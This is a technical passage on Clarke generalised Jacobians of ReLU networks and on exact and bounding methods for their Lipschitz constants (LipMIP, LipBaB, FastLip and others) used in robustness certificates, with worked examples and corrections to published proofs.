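The rewritten identity 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) fails the condition. For a function of one input, the condition requires that no two neurons switch at the same point, but both neurons here switch at zero.

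General position is sufficient but not necessary for the chain rule to give the correct set. The network σ(x) + σ(−x) is not in general position, for the same reason, but its chain-rule set at zero is [−1, 1], which is correct.

### Why the chain rule becomes exact

Jordan and Dimakis prove in Theorem 2 that, for a network in general position, the chain-rule set equals the generalised Jacobian at every input. In the proof, they count the linear pieces that touch a point x. If exactly k neurons switch at x, there are 2^k pieces, one for each on/off combination of those neurons.

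We prove the count by induction on k. First we remove one of the deepest of the k neurons. By the induction hypothesis, the smaller network has 2^(k−1) pieces around x. These pieces share a flat face P of dimension d − k + 1, on which the other k − 1 neurons all have input zero, and x lies in the interior of P. When we put the neuron back, its input is affine on each piece, so within each piece it switches across a hyperplane through x. This hyperplane can't contain P, because general position requires its intersection with P to have one dimension less than P. It therefore cuts through P at x, and so cuts through the piece. Each piece splits in two, which gives 2^k pieces.

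For the example network at the origin, k = 2 and the four pieces are the four wedges. The rewritten identity also has k = 2 at zero, but only two pieces meet there. The combinations "both on" and "both off", which give the false slopes 2 and 0, never occur.

When all 2^k combinations of slopes 0 and 1 occur near x, each gives the Jacobian of a piece next to x. At a kink of a piecewise-linear function, the generalised gradient is the convex hull of the gradients of the pieces that meet there, as *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) also proves. Slopes strictly between 0 and 1 add nothing outside this hull, because the chain rule's result is linear in each slope when the others stay fixed. We can therefore take the fractional slopes one at a time and write the result as a weighted average of the results with that slope set to 0 and to 1.

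This argument shows that the chain-rule set lies inside the hull and contains its corners. Jordan and Dimakis also conclude that the set is convex, which doesn't follow and can be false when there are two or more hidden layers. Near the origin, consider

σ(σ(x₁) + x₂) − ½σ(x₁)

A deeper network in general position can compute this function by adding constants that keep some neurons on. If σ(x₁) has slope s₁ and the outer ReLU has slope s₂, the chain rule gives (s₁s₂ − ½s₁, s₂). The four pieces at the origin have gradients (0, 0), (0, 1), (½, 1) and (−½, 0). The average of (0, 0) and (½, 1) is (¼, ½), so it belongs to the generalised gradient. The chain rule can't produce it, because a second coordinate of ½ requires s₂ = ½, which makes the first coordinate zero.

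The theorem is correct if we take the convex hull of the chain-rule set. Taking the hull doesn't affect Lipschitz constants, because a norm is convex and so reaches its maximum over the hull at a point in the original set. The largest norm in the chain-rule set over an open convex region therefore still equals the Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm LipMIP relies on this equality to compute the constant exactly.

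### Is "almost every network" enough?

The networks outside general position have measure zero in the space of weights and biases (Theorem 3). The proof adds neurons one at a time and relies mainly on the biases. The places where the earlier neurons switch, alone or together, form finitely many flat pieces. A new neuron has zero input on the whole of one such piece only if its bias takes one particular value, so only finitely many values are excluded.

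Weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution avoid these values with probability one, but real weights often come from other procedures. Many training programs start with all biases at zero, and some architectures have no biases. Like the controllers without biases, these networks fail the condition at the origin if they have more neurons than inputs.

Rounding can also make kinks coincide. The neurons σ(1.02x − 0.01) and σ(−0.97x + 0.02) switch at about x = 0.010 and x = 0.021. Rounding their weights and biases to one decimal place gives σ(x) and σ(−x), the pair in the identity examples.

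Pruning, which sets some weights to zero to make a network smaller, can break general position without causing a wrong slope. Suppose pruning sets all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero and the neuron has no bias. Its input is then zero for every input to the network, so it is always at its kink. The library multiplies whatever slope it uses there by the zero weights, so the neuron correctly contributes zero to the gradient.

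Lee, Park and Aiken point out that a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and that a finite set has measure zero. A statement that holds for almost every real number may therefore fail at every number a computer uses. They construct a program that computes a function with slope 1 and contains one pair of ReLUs for each representable number. At each of those numbers, automatic differentiation returns a wrong slope that the programmer can choose in advance.

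If each neuron in a ReLU network has its own bias, the share of parameter settings at which the network has no derivative with respect to its parameters is at most n/|M|, where n is the number of neurons and |M| is the number of representable values. For 10,000 neurons, this bound is about 2 in a million with 32-bit numbers and about 15% with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers it exceeds 1 and so gives no information. In an experiment described in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025), a random input to a random ReLU network put some neuron exactly at its kink with positive probability.

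The counting argument behind n/|M| also applies to derivatives with respect to the inputs, if we fix the input before choosing the parameters. For any values of the other parameters, at most one value of a neuron's bias makes its pre-activation exactly zero. The argument does not cover an adversary who chooses the input after seeing the weights.

Another of their theorems, which is easy to misapply to certificates, covers networks with a separate bias for every neuron. In these networks, backpropagation always returns the correct derivative with respect to the parameters where one exists, and an element of the generalised Jacobian where none exists. Convolutional layers usually share each bias among many neurons, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?*, Park, Chun and Lee (2024) extend the analysis to networks with max-pooling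 and report that practical networks satisfy their conditions for correctness.

The theorem covers slopes in the parameters, but certificates need slopes in the inputs. For example, at x = b₁ = b₂ = 0, the function σ(x + b₁) − σ(−x + b₂) has a kink in b₁ and b₂, and backpropagation's answer for them, (0, 0), is one of the generalised gradients. The function's slope in x at that point is 1, but backpropagation returns 0.

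A sound upper bound requires none of these conditions, because Clarke's inclusion holds for every ReLU network, whether its weights are random, trained, pruned or rounded. Without general position, LipMIP would return an upper bound instead of the exact Lipschitz constant.

The looseness also has a concrete meaning. Change the second neuron's bias in the rewritten identity by a tiny amount ε > 0, which gives

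2x − σ(x) + σ(−x − ε)

Between −ε and 0 both neurons are now off and the slope is 2, so the bound of 2, which was loose for the identity, is exact for this network. In general, if every neuron has its own bias, arbitrarily small changes to the biases can switch each neuron at its kink on or off separately. Every combination of slopes 0 and 1 in the chain-rule set therefore gives the true Jacobian of an almost identical network. If the deployed weights may differ slightly from the certified ones, the loose bound is less conservative than it looks.

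### Computing one true slope

Some algorithms need an element of the generalised Jacobian itself. Khan and Barton (2013), in *Evaluating an element of the Clarke generalized Jacobian*, cite as examples bundle methods, which minimise functions with kinks, and semismooth Newton methods, which solve equations with kinks. The paper shows how to compute such an element for any finite composition of known piecewise differentiable functions. Khan and Barton (2012) treat compositions of absolute values and smooth functions.

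The difficulty is to choose slopes that are consistent with one another. The survey *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) gives the example |t| − |t|. If the two absolute values receive different slopes at zero, the computed slope of the difference is wrong, although each slope is allowed on its own. Yurii Nesterov worked on this problem in the 1980s, and his later method, lexicographic differentiation, uses directions to choose the slopes. For a ReLU network, the method moves a very short distance from x in one direction and checks which of the neurons at their kinks turn on or off. If a neuron's input stays at zero, it tries a second direction, then a third, until the directions span the whole space. All neurons then have the slopes of a single linear piece that actually exists next to x.

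In the example network, moving from the origin in the direction (1, 1) turns the first neuron on and leaves the second at zero. Moving further in the direction (0, 1) turns the second off, which gives the gradient (1, 1) of the upper wedge.

Kakade and Lee credit this idea as the basis of Khan and Barton's work, but note that its cost often grows with the number of inputs. Their own method replaces the list of directions with a single random one:

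1. Choose a direction v at random.
2. Run the network at x, computing for every intermediate value how fast it changes in the direction v.
3. If a neuron's input is zero, treat the neuron as on if its input is rising or constant, and as off if it is falling.
4. Run backpropagation with these slopes.

For σ(x) − σ(−x) at zero, the direction v = 1 turns the first neuron on and the second off, and v = −1 does the opposite. Either direction gives the correct slope, 1. In the example network, each wedge covers a quarter of the directions at the origin, so the method returns each of the four gradients with probability 1/4.

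A random direction leads into the interior of a piece with probability one, so the result is an element of the generalised gradient. The method needs at most six times as much computation as running the program, however many inputs there are. Kakade and Lee recommend a version that raises this factor to ten because it may need less memory.

The guarantee depends on how the library's functions are programmed. A ReLU may test whether x ≥ 0 but not whether x³ ≥ 0, because x³ has derivative zero at zero, so its derivative along the direction v can't be used to identify the branch. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, and Kakade and Lee leave numerical stability as an open question.

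These methods don't lead to an upper bound. According to *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, even finding two different elements of the generalised gradient is NP-hard. A certificate therefore has to use a larger set that is easier to describe, such as the chain-rule set.

### Conservative fields

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, left the algorithm unchanged and worked out what it computes. They assign to each input x a nonempty compact set D(x), such that limits of elements at points approaching x belong to D(x). The assignment is a conservative field for a locally Lipschitz function f if, along every curve x(t) that is the integral of its velocity,

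d/dt f(x(t)) = v·x′(t) for every v in D(x(t))

at almost every time t. An equivalent definition, which explains the name, requires the integral of v·x′(t) around any closed loop to be zero, whichever elements v we pick.

For the function x, we can take D(x) = {1} away from zero and D(0) = [0, 2], the chain-rule set of the rewritten identity. The false slopes at zero don't cause errors in the rate of change along a curve, except possibly at a set of times of measure zero, because the curve either spends no measurable time at zero or has velocity zero for almost all the time it is there. In the example network, the chain-rule set along the kink x₁ = x₂ > 0 consists of the vectors (1 − s, 1 + s). For a curve that moves along this kink with velocity (1, 1), every s gives the correct rate of change, 2.

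Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient at almost every input. They also prove that its convex hull at every input contains Clarke's generalised gradient, which is therefore the smallest convex-valued conservative field. Automatic differentiation returns elements of a conservative field if each basic operation has a valid derivative rule. *MASLA* (2025) warns that custom derivative rules and programs with branches may not meet this condition.

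Conservative fields also give a Lipschitz bound. If every element of the field on the segment from x to y has dual norm at most M, integrating the equation above along that segment shows that |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ M‖y − x‖. This proves, without Clarke's mean value theorem, that the chain-rule bound is sound.

On an open convex region, ordinary backpropagation returns the true gradient at almost every input, and those gradients determine the Lipschitz constant. A proof that bounds the backpropagated gradient at every input in the region therefore gives a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant, even with s fixed at 0. Checking any finite sample of inputs is not enough.

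## 2020 to 2021: computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network

CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published in 2018, estimates the Lipschitz constant from gradients computed at many random inputs. It groups these gradients into batches and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a probability distribution for maxima to these records and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate. The method assumes that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis point out that earlier proofs of this formula covered only functions with a single output and a continuous derivative, whereas a ReLU classifier has kinks and usually several outputs. They proved a version that covers such classifiers and used it to build LipMIP, to their knowledge the first algorithm that computes the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network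 exactly.

### The constant as a largest norm

Choose one norm for inputs and one for outputs. The norm ‖M‖ of a matrix is then the largest value of ‖Mv‖ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. For a network with one output, this is the dual norm of the gradient. Theorem 1 in Jordan and Dimakis's paper states that on an open region X

L(f, X) = sup { ‖G‖ : G ∈ ∂f(x), x ∈ X }

where sup means the smallest number that no ‖G‖ exceeds.

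The constant is at least this large. If f has Jacobian J at a point z, there is a unit vector v with ‖Jv‖ = ‖J‖. A short step of length t from z along v changes the output by about t‖J‖, with an error that shrinks faster than t, so the ratio of output change to input change approaches ‖J‖ as t goes to 0. This half of the proof needs an open region, so that a short step in any direction stays inside. For example, the function x₂ is constant on the x₁ axis, although its gradient has length 1.

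The other half follows from the vector mean value theorem. Any bound on the norms of the generalised Jacobians along a segment also bounds the ratio of output change to input change between the segment's endpoints.

Jordan and Dimakis prove this half by integrating derivatives along the segment instead. They use a lemma that, in any given direction, the derivative at a non-differentiable point is never larger than the largest derivative at differentiable points. Their proof of the lemma has a gap because they choose a nearby differentiable point that depends on the step length, then let the step length shrink while keeping the point fixed. The lemma is still true, and the short-segment argument used to show that Clarke's two definitions agree also proves it.

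*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for a class of functions that includes all ReLU networks. The proof replaces the segment with a slightly longer path that crosses the kinks finitely many times, and adds up the changes in the function's value between crossings. In the example network f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), the segment from (1, 1) to (2, 2) runs along a kink. A detour through (1.5 + ε, 1.5 − ε) lies in the wedge with gradient (0, 2) and is only 2ε longer in the max norm.

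The largest norm among a ReLU network's generalised gradients can be found from differentiable points alone. Generalised gradients add only limits and weighted averages of Jacobians, which can't raise the supremum of the norms. For some functions, the supremum is reached only at a kink. Near zero, for example, the slopes of |x| − x² approach 1 and −1 without reaching them, but both belong to the generalised gradient at zero. But a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so the largest norm always occurs inside one of them, and an algorithm can search the pieces and ignore the kinks.

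### The missing condition

The theorem is stated for any open region, but its proof uses the segment between the two inputs, so the region must contain that segment. Nazarov and colleagues note in a footnote that the theorem should require convexity. Without convexity, the formula can fail for σ(x) − σ(x − 1), the same function that refuted the unrestricted version of Jin and Lavaei's lemma. On the union of the intervals (−1, 0) and (1, 2), its derivative is zero everywhere, so the formula gives 0, but the Lipschitz constant is 1.

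On a region that isn't convex, the largest Jacobian norm is still a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it may be too small to serve as the upper bound a certificate needs. LipMIP avoids this problem because it works on neighbourhoods of polytopes, which are convex regions with flat sides. A robustness certificate compares other inputs with one fixed input x, so the region doesn't have to be fully convex. It only has to contain the line segment from x to each of its points.

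For the example network, the theorem gives a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the max norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values of the entries in any of its four gradients. From (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), each coordinate changes by 0.5 and the output rises from 1 to 2, so the network attains this constant.

### How hard is the computation?

The gradients of a small network are easy to list, but the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard. Their result left open whether a fast algorithm could approximate the constant closely.

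Jordan and Dimakis's Theorem 4 shows that, for the max norm and the 1-norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network with d inputs to within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. When c is small, this factor is almost proportional to d. The theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, according to which no algorithm solves 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, in less than exponential time.

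The proof turns a graph into a network. The network has one input per vertex, which a first layer clips to the range from −1 to 1. A second layer has one neuron per vertex, which switches on only if the vertex's own input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. The neurons of two neighbouring vertices therefore can't both be on, so the vertices whose neurons are on form an independent set, which is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Even approximating the size of the largest independent set is known to be extremely hard.

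With suitable output weights, each active neuron adds exactly 1 to the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For example, if three vertices are connected in a row, A–B–C, and have inputs 0.97, −0.97 and 0.97, the neurons for A and C are active and contribute (½, −½, 0) and (0, −½, ½) to the gradient. Their sum is (½, −1, ½), whose absolute values add up to 2, the size of the largest independent set {A, C}. An algorithm that approximated the Lipschitz constant of such networks would therefore approximate the size of the largest independent set equally well.

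(In the main text, Jordan and Dimakis describe d as the size of the network's encoding. Their construction supports the claim only for the number of inputs, because the network also needs weights for every edge, and a dense graph has far more edges than vertices.)

One input with a gradient of norm k is enough to prove that the constant is at least k. But checking a proposed upper bound is coNP-complete, so if NP ≠ coNP, as is widely conjectured, some correct upper bounds have no short proof. These hardness results are for worst-case networks, and the problem may be much easier for trained ones.

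### LipMIP

LipMIP accepts exponential time in the worst case and describes the search over Jacobians as a mixed-integer program. Such a program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Jordan and Dimakis build it from three operators:

- An affine operator computes Wx + b.
- The conditional operator C(x) is 1 if x > 0 and 0 if x < 0. At x = 0 it may be either.
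- The switch operator S(x, a) = xa passes x on if a = 1 and returns 0 if a = 0.

A ReLU is σ(x) = S(x, C(x)). Backpropagation uses the same parts, since at each layer it multiplies by the weights, then keeps each entry whose neuron is on and sets the rest to zero. The program contains both the forward and the backward pass, which share one variable a for each neuron. This ties each slope to an input that can produce it. Each absolute value in the norm adds two more ReLUs, because |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x).

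The conditional and switch operators become linear inequalities once lower and upper limits l and u are known for their inputs, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u. For a = C(x), the inequalities are

l(1 − a) ≤ x ≤ ua

With a = 1 they require x to lie between 0 and u, and with a = 0 between l and 0. For y = S(x, a), four inequalities are enough:

x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a) and la ≤ y ≤ ua

These force y = x if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. LipMIP obtains the limits by passing a box of inputs through the network and enlarging it where needed to keep it a box.

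Jordan and Dimakis print different inequalities for the conditional operator, x ≥ (a − 1)u and x ≤ a(1 − l) − 1, but these wrongly exclude every x between −1 and 0, since a = 1 requires x ≥ 0 and a = 0 requires x ≤ −1. For example, in σ(x + 1) − σ(x) on the interval (−0.5, 0.5), the first neuron is always on, so the slope is 1 − a, where a is the second neuron's value. The printed inequalities allow only a = 1 and give a Lipschitz constant of 0, although the true constant is 1. An implementation of LipMIP based on the paper should use the corrected inequalities.

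For a network in general position, the program's maximum is the network's exact Lipschitz constant on a small neighbourhood of the polytope. This can differ from the constant on the polytope itself if a kink lies on the boundary, because the conditional operator then also allows the slope just outside the polytope.

### Relaxing the program

If the 0/1 variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. Jordan and Dimakis call this version LipLP. Every feasible solution of LipMIP is also feasible for LipLP, so LipLP's maximum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

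On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, both neurons of the example network are undecided. With a₁ and a₂ for the two neurons, the gradient is (a₁ − a₂, a₁ + a₂), and LipMIP maximises

|a₁ − a₂| + a₁ + a₂

Three of the four 0/1 combinations give 2 and the other gives 0, so LipMIP returns 2. LipLP also relaxes the variables that encode the absolute value. Its only upper bound on |a₁ − a₂| is then 1, even when a₁ = a₂. The relaxed objective therefore reaches 3 at a₁ = a₂ = 1, and LipLP overestimates the constant by 50%.

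Stopping LipMIP early also gives a sound upper bound, but in 2020 this saved little time unless the allowed gap was large. On small random networks, the full computation took 363 seconds on average, and stopping once the solver had guaranteed a gap of at most 10% took 356 seconds. Allowing a gap of 100% reduced the time to 133 seconds, with an average error of 92%.

Networks with many classes need additional computation, because the tightest certificate uses a separate Lipschitz constant for the difference between the winning score and each other class's score. In an experiment with 100 classes, computing these constants one by one took 98 seconds and gave an average result of 72, while a single program covering all the other classes took about 7 seconds and gave 350. Jordan and Dimakis describe the second result as the looser bound. However, their formula for the separate computations takes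 the smallest of the constants, and a single constant that is valid for all the other classes can't be smaller than the largest, so the comparison exaggerates how much looser the faster program's bound is.

### The comparison of 2020

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the errors of other methods on two kinds of small network. The first kind distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST and had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons and two outputs. Its regions were max-norm balls of radius 0.1. The second kind had 10 inputs and was trained on synthetic data, with the whole unit cube as the region. The table gives average times and errors in the max norm.

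| Method | Guarantee | MNIST time | MNIST error | Synthetic time | Synthetic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | none | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s | 0 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
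| LipSDP | none in this variant | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | none | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

FastLip multiplies intervals of possible slopes through the layers. SeqLip, by Virmaux and Scaman, splits the network by layer and estimates each part with a greedy search.

For a certificate, whether an estimate of the Lipschitz constant is too high or too low matters more than the size of the error. An overestimate of 39% reduces the certified radius to 72% of what the exact constant would give. CLEVER's underestimate on the MNIST networks would enlarge the radius by 59%, with no proof that the label stays the same in the added region. CLEVER used 512,000 gradients for each estimate, yet came only slightly closer to the exact constant than the largest of 1,000 gradients did. On the synthetic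 networks it overestimated the constant, so its estimate can't serve as an upper or a lower bound.

LipLP and FastLip gave the tightest upper bounds on the MNIST networks, but LipSDP and SeqLip were far more accurate on the synthetic ones. This is probably due in large part to the input regions, which were small balls for MNIST and a whole cube for the synthetic networks. LipLP and FastLip use the fact that many neurons stay on or stay off within a small ball, but fewer do so over a whole cube. LipSDP and SeqLip bound the slope over all inputs, so a small region gives them no advantage.

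LipSDP and SeqLip are also at a disadvantage because they work in the Euclidean norm. Jordan and Dimakis converted their results by multiplying by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for the MNIST networks and about 3.2 for the synthetic ones. For perturbations measured in the 1-norm, they applied the same factor unnecessarily, since no entry of a gradient exceeds the gradient's Euclidean length. The error they reported for LipSDP on the MNIST networks in that norm, 16,147%, would be about 480% without the factor of 28.

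For the comparison, Jordan and Dimakis chose LipSDP-Network as the tightest variant. It uses the coupled multipliers that Pauli and colleagues showed that same year to be invalid, so its figures are not guaranteed upper bounds, although the original table lists them as such.

The exact values were also useful for studying training. On a small network with two inputs, both the Lipschitz constant and the errors of the faster methods grew during training. An L2 penalty on the weights, which people often add to keep a network smooth, led to a larger constant than no penalty. Training on adversarial examples gave the smallest constant. The faster methods were too inaccurate to show these differences, though one two-dimensional dataset can't establish a general rule.

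These figures come from a desktop computer in 2020 and from networks with at most about 80 hidden neurons. The running times varied widely, and on the MNIST networks the standard deviation of LipMIP's running time was as large as the mean. Jordan and Dimakis didn't expect the method to scale to large image classifiers.

### LipBaB

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) replaced the general-purpose solver with a branch-and-bound search designed for this problem. The search repeatedly divides the problem and discards the parts that can't contain the answer. LipBaB works for every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm, whereas LipMIP handles the max norm, the 1-norm and some other norms that linear inequalities can describe. LipBaB can also compute global constants.

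1. Bound the input of every neuron over the region, and mark the neuron as on, off or undecided.
2. Give undecided neurons the slope interval [0, 1], and multiply the weights and slopes through the network with interval arithmetic. The result is an interval for each entry of the Jacobian.
3. Replace each interval by its largest absolute value. The norm of this matrix is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.
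4. Take the part of the region with the largest bound and choose an undecided neuron in it. Split the part into one piece where the neuron is on and one where it is off.
5. Discard empty pieces, compute new bounds for the others, and repeat from step 4.

For the first step, LipBaB keeps each neuron's input as a formula in earlier variables for as long as possible. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1] for x − x, while the formula simplifies to 0. To split, LipBaB chooses an undecided neuron from the earliest layer that has one. All neurons in earlier layers are already decided, so the chosen neuron's input is a linear function of the network's input, and the boundary between the two pieces is flat. A linear program can check whether a piece is empty.

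A piece with no undecided neurons has a single Jacobian, whose norm is a lower bound on the constant for the whole region. The search ends when the largest remaining upper bound equals the best lower bound. If the user accepts an answer up to twice the true constant, the search can stop once the upper bound is at most twice the lower one.

On the example network over the same square, the two Jacobian entries start with the intervals [−1, 1] and [0, 2], which give the bound 3, as LipLP did. Splitting on the first neuron gives the bound 2 where it is off and 3 where it is on. The search then splits the part where the first neuron is on according to the second neuron, which gives two pieces with gradients (0, 2) and (1, 1), both of size 2. The largest upper bound is now 2, which equals the lower bound, so the search ends without splitting the part where the first neuron is off. It has examined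 five regions, counting the original square. With N linear pieces, the search examines at most 2N − 1 regions, which is seven here.

In LipBaB, Bhowmick and colleagues define the pieces with strict inequalities, so each neuron's input is either positive or negative throughout a piece. In exact arithmetic, this avoids the false slopes that arise when kinks coincide. For example, 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) equals x, and a slope of 2 would require both x < 0 and −x < 0. No input satisfies both, so LipBaB discards this combination, while LipMIP accepts it at x = 0. In practice, a linear-programming solver tolerates violations of the inequalities, up to one ten-millionth in their experiments, so it could also accept the combination at x = 0. Bhowmick and colleagues expect such cases to be very rare, and the error can only make the computed constant too large.

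The largest test network had 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and three outputs. The region was a box with sides of length 0.1.

| Norm | First bound | Time | Bound within a factor of 2 | Time | Exact value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 131.7 | 0.2 s | 33.9 | 9.4 s | 19.4 | 56.0 s |
| Euclidean | 139.8 | 0.2 s | 30.7 | 19.1 s | 19.5 | 78.9 s |
| Max norm | 272.4 | 0.2 s | 63.0 | 18.9 s | 39.1 | 60.0 s |

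The first bounds were about seven times too large, and most of the improvement came in the first third of the running time. Stopping early was so much more worthwhile here than in the LipMIP experiments, although the two used different networks, regions and computers. Bhowmick and colleagues observed that the search slows later, as the number of parts grows exponentially.

### What samples and random networks can tell

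Each sampled gradient gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If that bound is close to a proven upper bound, an exact computation isn't necessary. In principle, sampling can get arbitrarily close to the constant, because the gradients at almost every input determine it.

A finite sample can still miss a small, steep piece. The function 100σ(x − 0.5) − 100σ(x − 0.5001) has slope 100 on an interval of length 0.0001 and slope 0 elsewhere. If 5,000 inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them miss this interval is 61%, in which case the estimate is 0.

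Nazarov and colleagues therefore sample more often where earlier gradients were large or varied widely. They tested this on networks that distinguish 1s from 7s, and reported the best of five runs. With one hidden layer of 8 neurons, the estimate from 5,000 samples was within 0.01% of LipMIP's value. With two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, the estimate from uniform sampling was 21% too low after 150,000 samples, and the estimate from the adaptive method was 17% too low. The adaptive method took 45 seconds, whereas LipMIP found the exact value in 6 seconds.

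On a network with five hidden layers of 8 neurons, LipMIP reached its 300-second time limit. Sampling gave 94 and LipSDP gave 429. Nazarov and colleagues take the gap as evidence that LipSDP is very loose, but the samples could equally have missed the steepest pieces. If the LipSDP figure is a sound upper bound, we know only that the constant lies between 94 and 429.

Theory gives a more precise answer for networks with random weights. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study the weights with which training typically starts. For a network with d inputs, h hidden layers and no biases, they prove that with high probability the global Lipschitz constant is, up to a constant factor,

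d^(1−1/p) √(1 + ln h)

if the p-norm measures the inputs and p is at least 2. In the max norm, the first factor is simply d. The second grows very slowly with depth, from 1 for one hidden layer to about 2.4 for a hundred.

For these norms, the gradient at a single fixed input gives the constant up to a factor of order √(1 + ln h), so the steepest piece of such a network is not much steeper than a typical one. For p below 2, a single gradient doesn't give the right order of magnitude.

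The proof requires layers with a width of at least the order of dh⁶, which is more than 570,000 for 784 inputs and three hidden layers. With biases, the lower bounds still hold, but the known upper bounds grow with the square root of the depth. The results also don't cover trained weights.

Setting every bias in a ReLU network to zero never increases its global Lipschitz constant. Dirksen and colleagues use this fact for networks with biases, and it holds for all weights, trained or random. Very far from the origin, the biases are negligible compared with the input, so the network has nearly the same slopes there as its version without biases. The exact constant of the version without biases is therefore a lower bound for the original network's constant, though it can be a poor one. For example, σ(x) − σ(x − 1) has constant 1, but without its bias it is zero everywhere, so the bound is 0.

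## 2018 to 2025: bounding every generalised Jacobian over a region

LipMIP and LipBaB find the exact Lipschitz constant by searching through combinations of active neurons, which takes too long for most networks. A certificate needs only an upper bound, which we can get without a search by enclosing all the generalised Jacobians over a region in one larger set. The methods below differ mainly in how they describe that set.

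### The common scheme

Take a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_m and a convex region, such as all inputs within max-norm distance ε of a given input.

1. Find a range [l, u] that contains each neuron's input over the region.
2. Give the neuron slope 1 if l ≥ 0, slope 0 if u ≤ 0, and the interval [0, 1] if l < 0 < u.
3. Enclose the product W_m D_{m−1} W_{m−1} … D₁W₁ for all slopes that step 2 allows, where the diagonal matrix D_k holds the slopes of layer k.
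4. Compute an upper bound on the norm of every matrix in the enclosure.

The enclosure contains every generalised Jacobian because step 2 allows every slope a neuron can have at any point in the region. The slope is 1 where the neuron's input is positive and 0 where it is negative. An undecided neuron may also have input zero, where Clarke's set is [0, 1].

If a neuron's input range only touches zero, we can replace the neuron without changing the network's function in the region. We replace it with the identity if its input is never negative, and with zero if its input is never positive. After these replacements, the products in step 3 include the whole chain-rule set at the point. By Clarke's chain rule, the generalised Jacobian lies in the convex hull of that set. If the enclosure consists of one interval per matrix entry, it is convex and therefore contains the hull.

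### The interval recursion of FastLip

FastLip uses one interval per entry. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, take the neuron ranges from a companion method, FastLin, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · y ≤ σ(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

Substituting these lines layer by layer bounds each neuron's input above and below by linear functions of the network's input. On a ball of radius ε around x₀, a linear function A·x + c ranges from A·x₀ + c − ε‖A‖\* to A·x₀ + c + ε‖A‖\*, so the ranges can be computed directly, without an optimisation solver.

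The recursion then tracks derivatives. Suppose the derivative of neuron i's input with respect to the coordinate x_k lies in [a_ik, b_ik]. In the first layer, both ends equal the weight. Passing through the neuron turns this interval into [p_ik, q_ik]:

| Neuron | p_ik | q_ik |
|---|---|---|
| on | a_ik | b_ik |
| off | 0 | 0 |
| undecided | min(0, a_ik) | max(0, b_ik) |

A neuron j in the next layer, with incoming weights w_ji, then has the bounds

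a_jk = Σᵢ (w_ji⁺ p_ik − w_ji⁻ q_ik)

b_jk = Σᵢ (w_ji⁺ q_ik − w_ji⁻ p_ik)

where w⁺ = max(w, 0) and w⁻ = max(−w, 0). A positive weight preserves the order of the two ends and a negative weight swaps them.

For a classifier, the last layer computes the difference between the winning score and a rival's score. If the final intervals are [a_k, b_k], let v_k be the larger of |a_k| and |b_k|. Then L = ‖v‖\* is a sound Lipschitz bound on the ball, and with margin m the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and ε. We can repeat this for different values of ε and keep the largest certified radius.

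Weng and colleagues point out that the multiplication can also start at the output. With one score difference and 784 pixels, this tracks one row of derivatives instead of 784 columns. The two orders can give different intervals, but both are sound.

### One slope counted as two

The example network f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) equals 1 at (1, 0.5). If each coordinate can change by up to 0.5 from this point, the first neuron's input lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so that neuron is always on. The second neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so that neuron can be on or off.

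| | Derivative in x₁ | Derivative in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, after its slope | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron, after its slope | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| Output: first minus second | [0, 1] | [1, 2] |

The largest absolute values are 1 and 2, so the bound in the max norm is 3 and the certified radius is 1/3. The true Lipschitz constant is 2, which certifies a radius of 0.5. No larger radius is possible, because f reaches zero at (1, 0).

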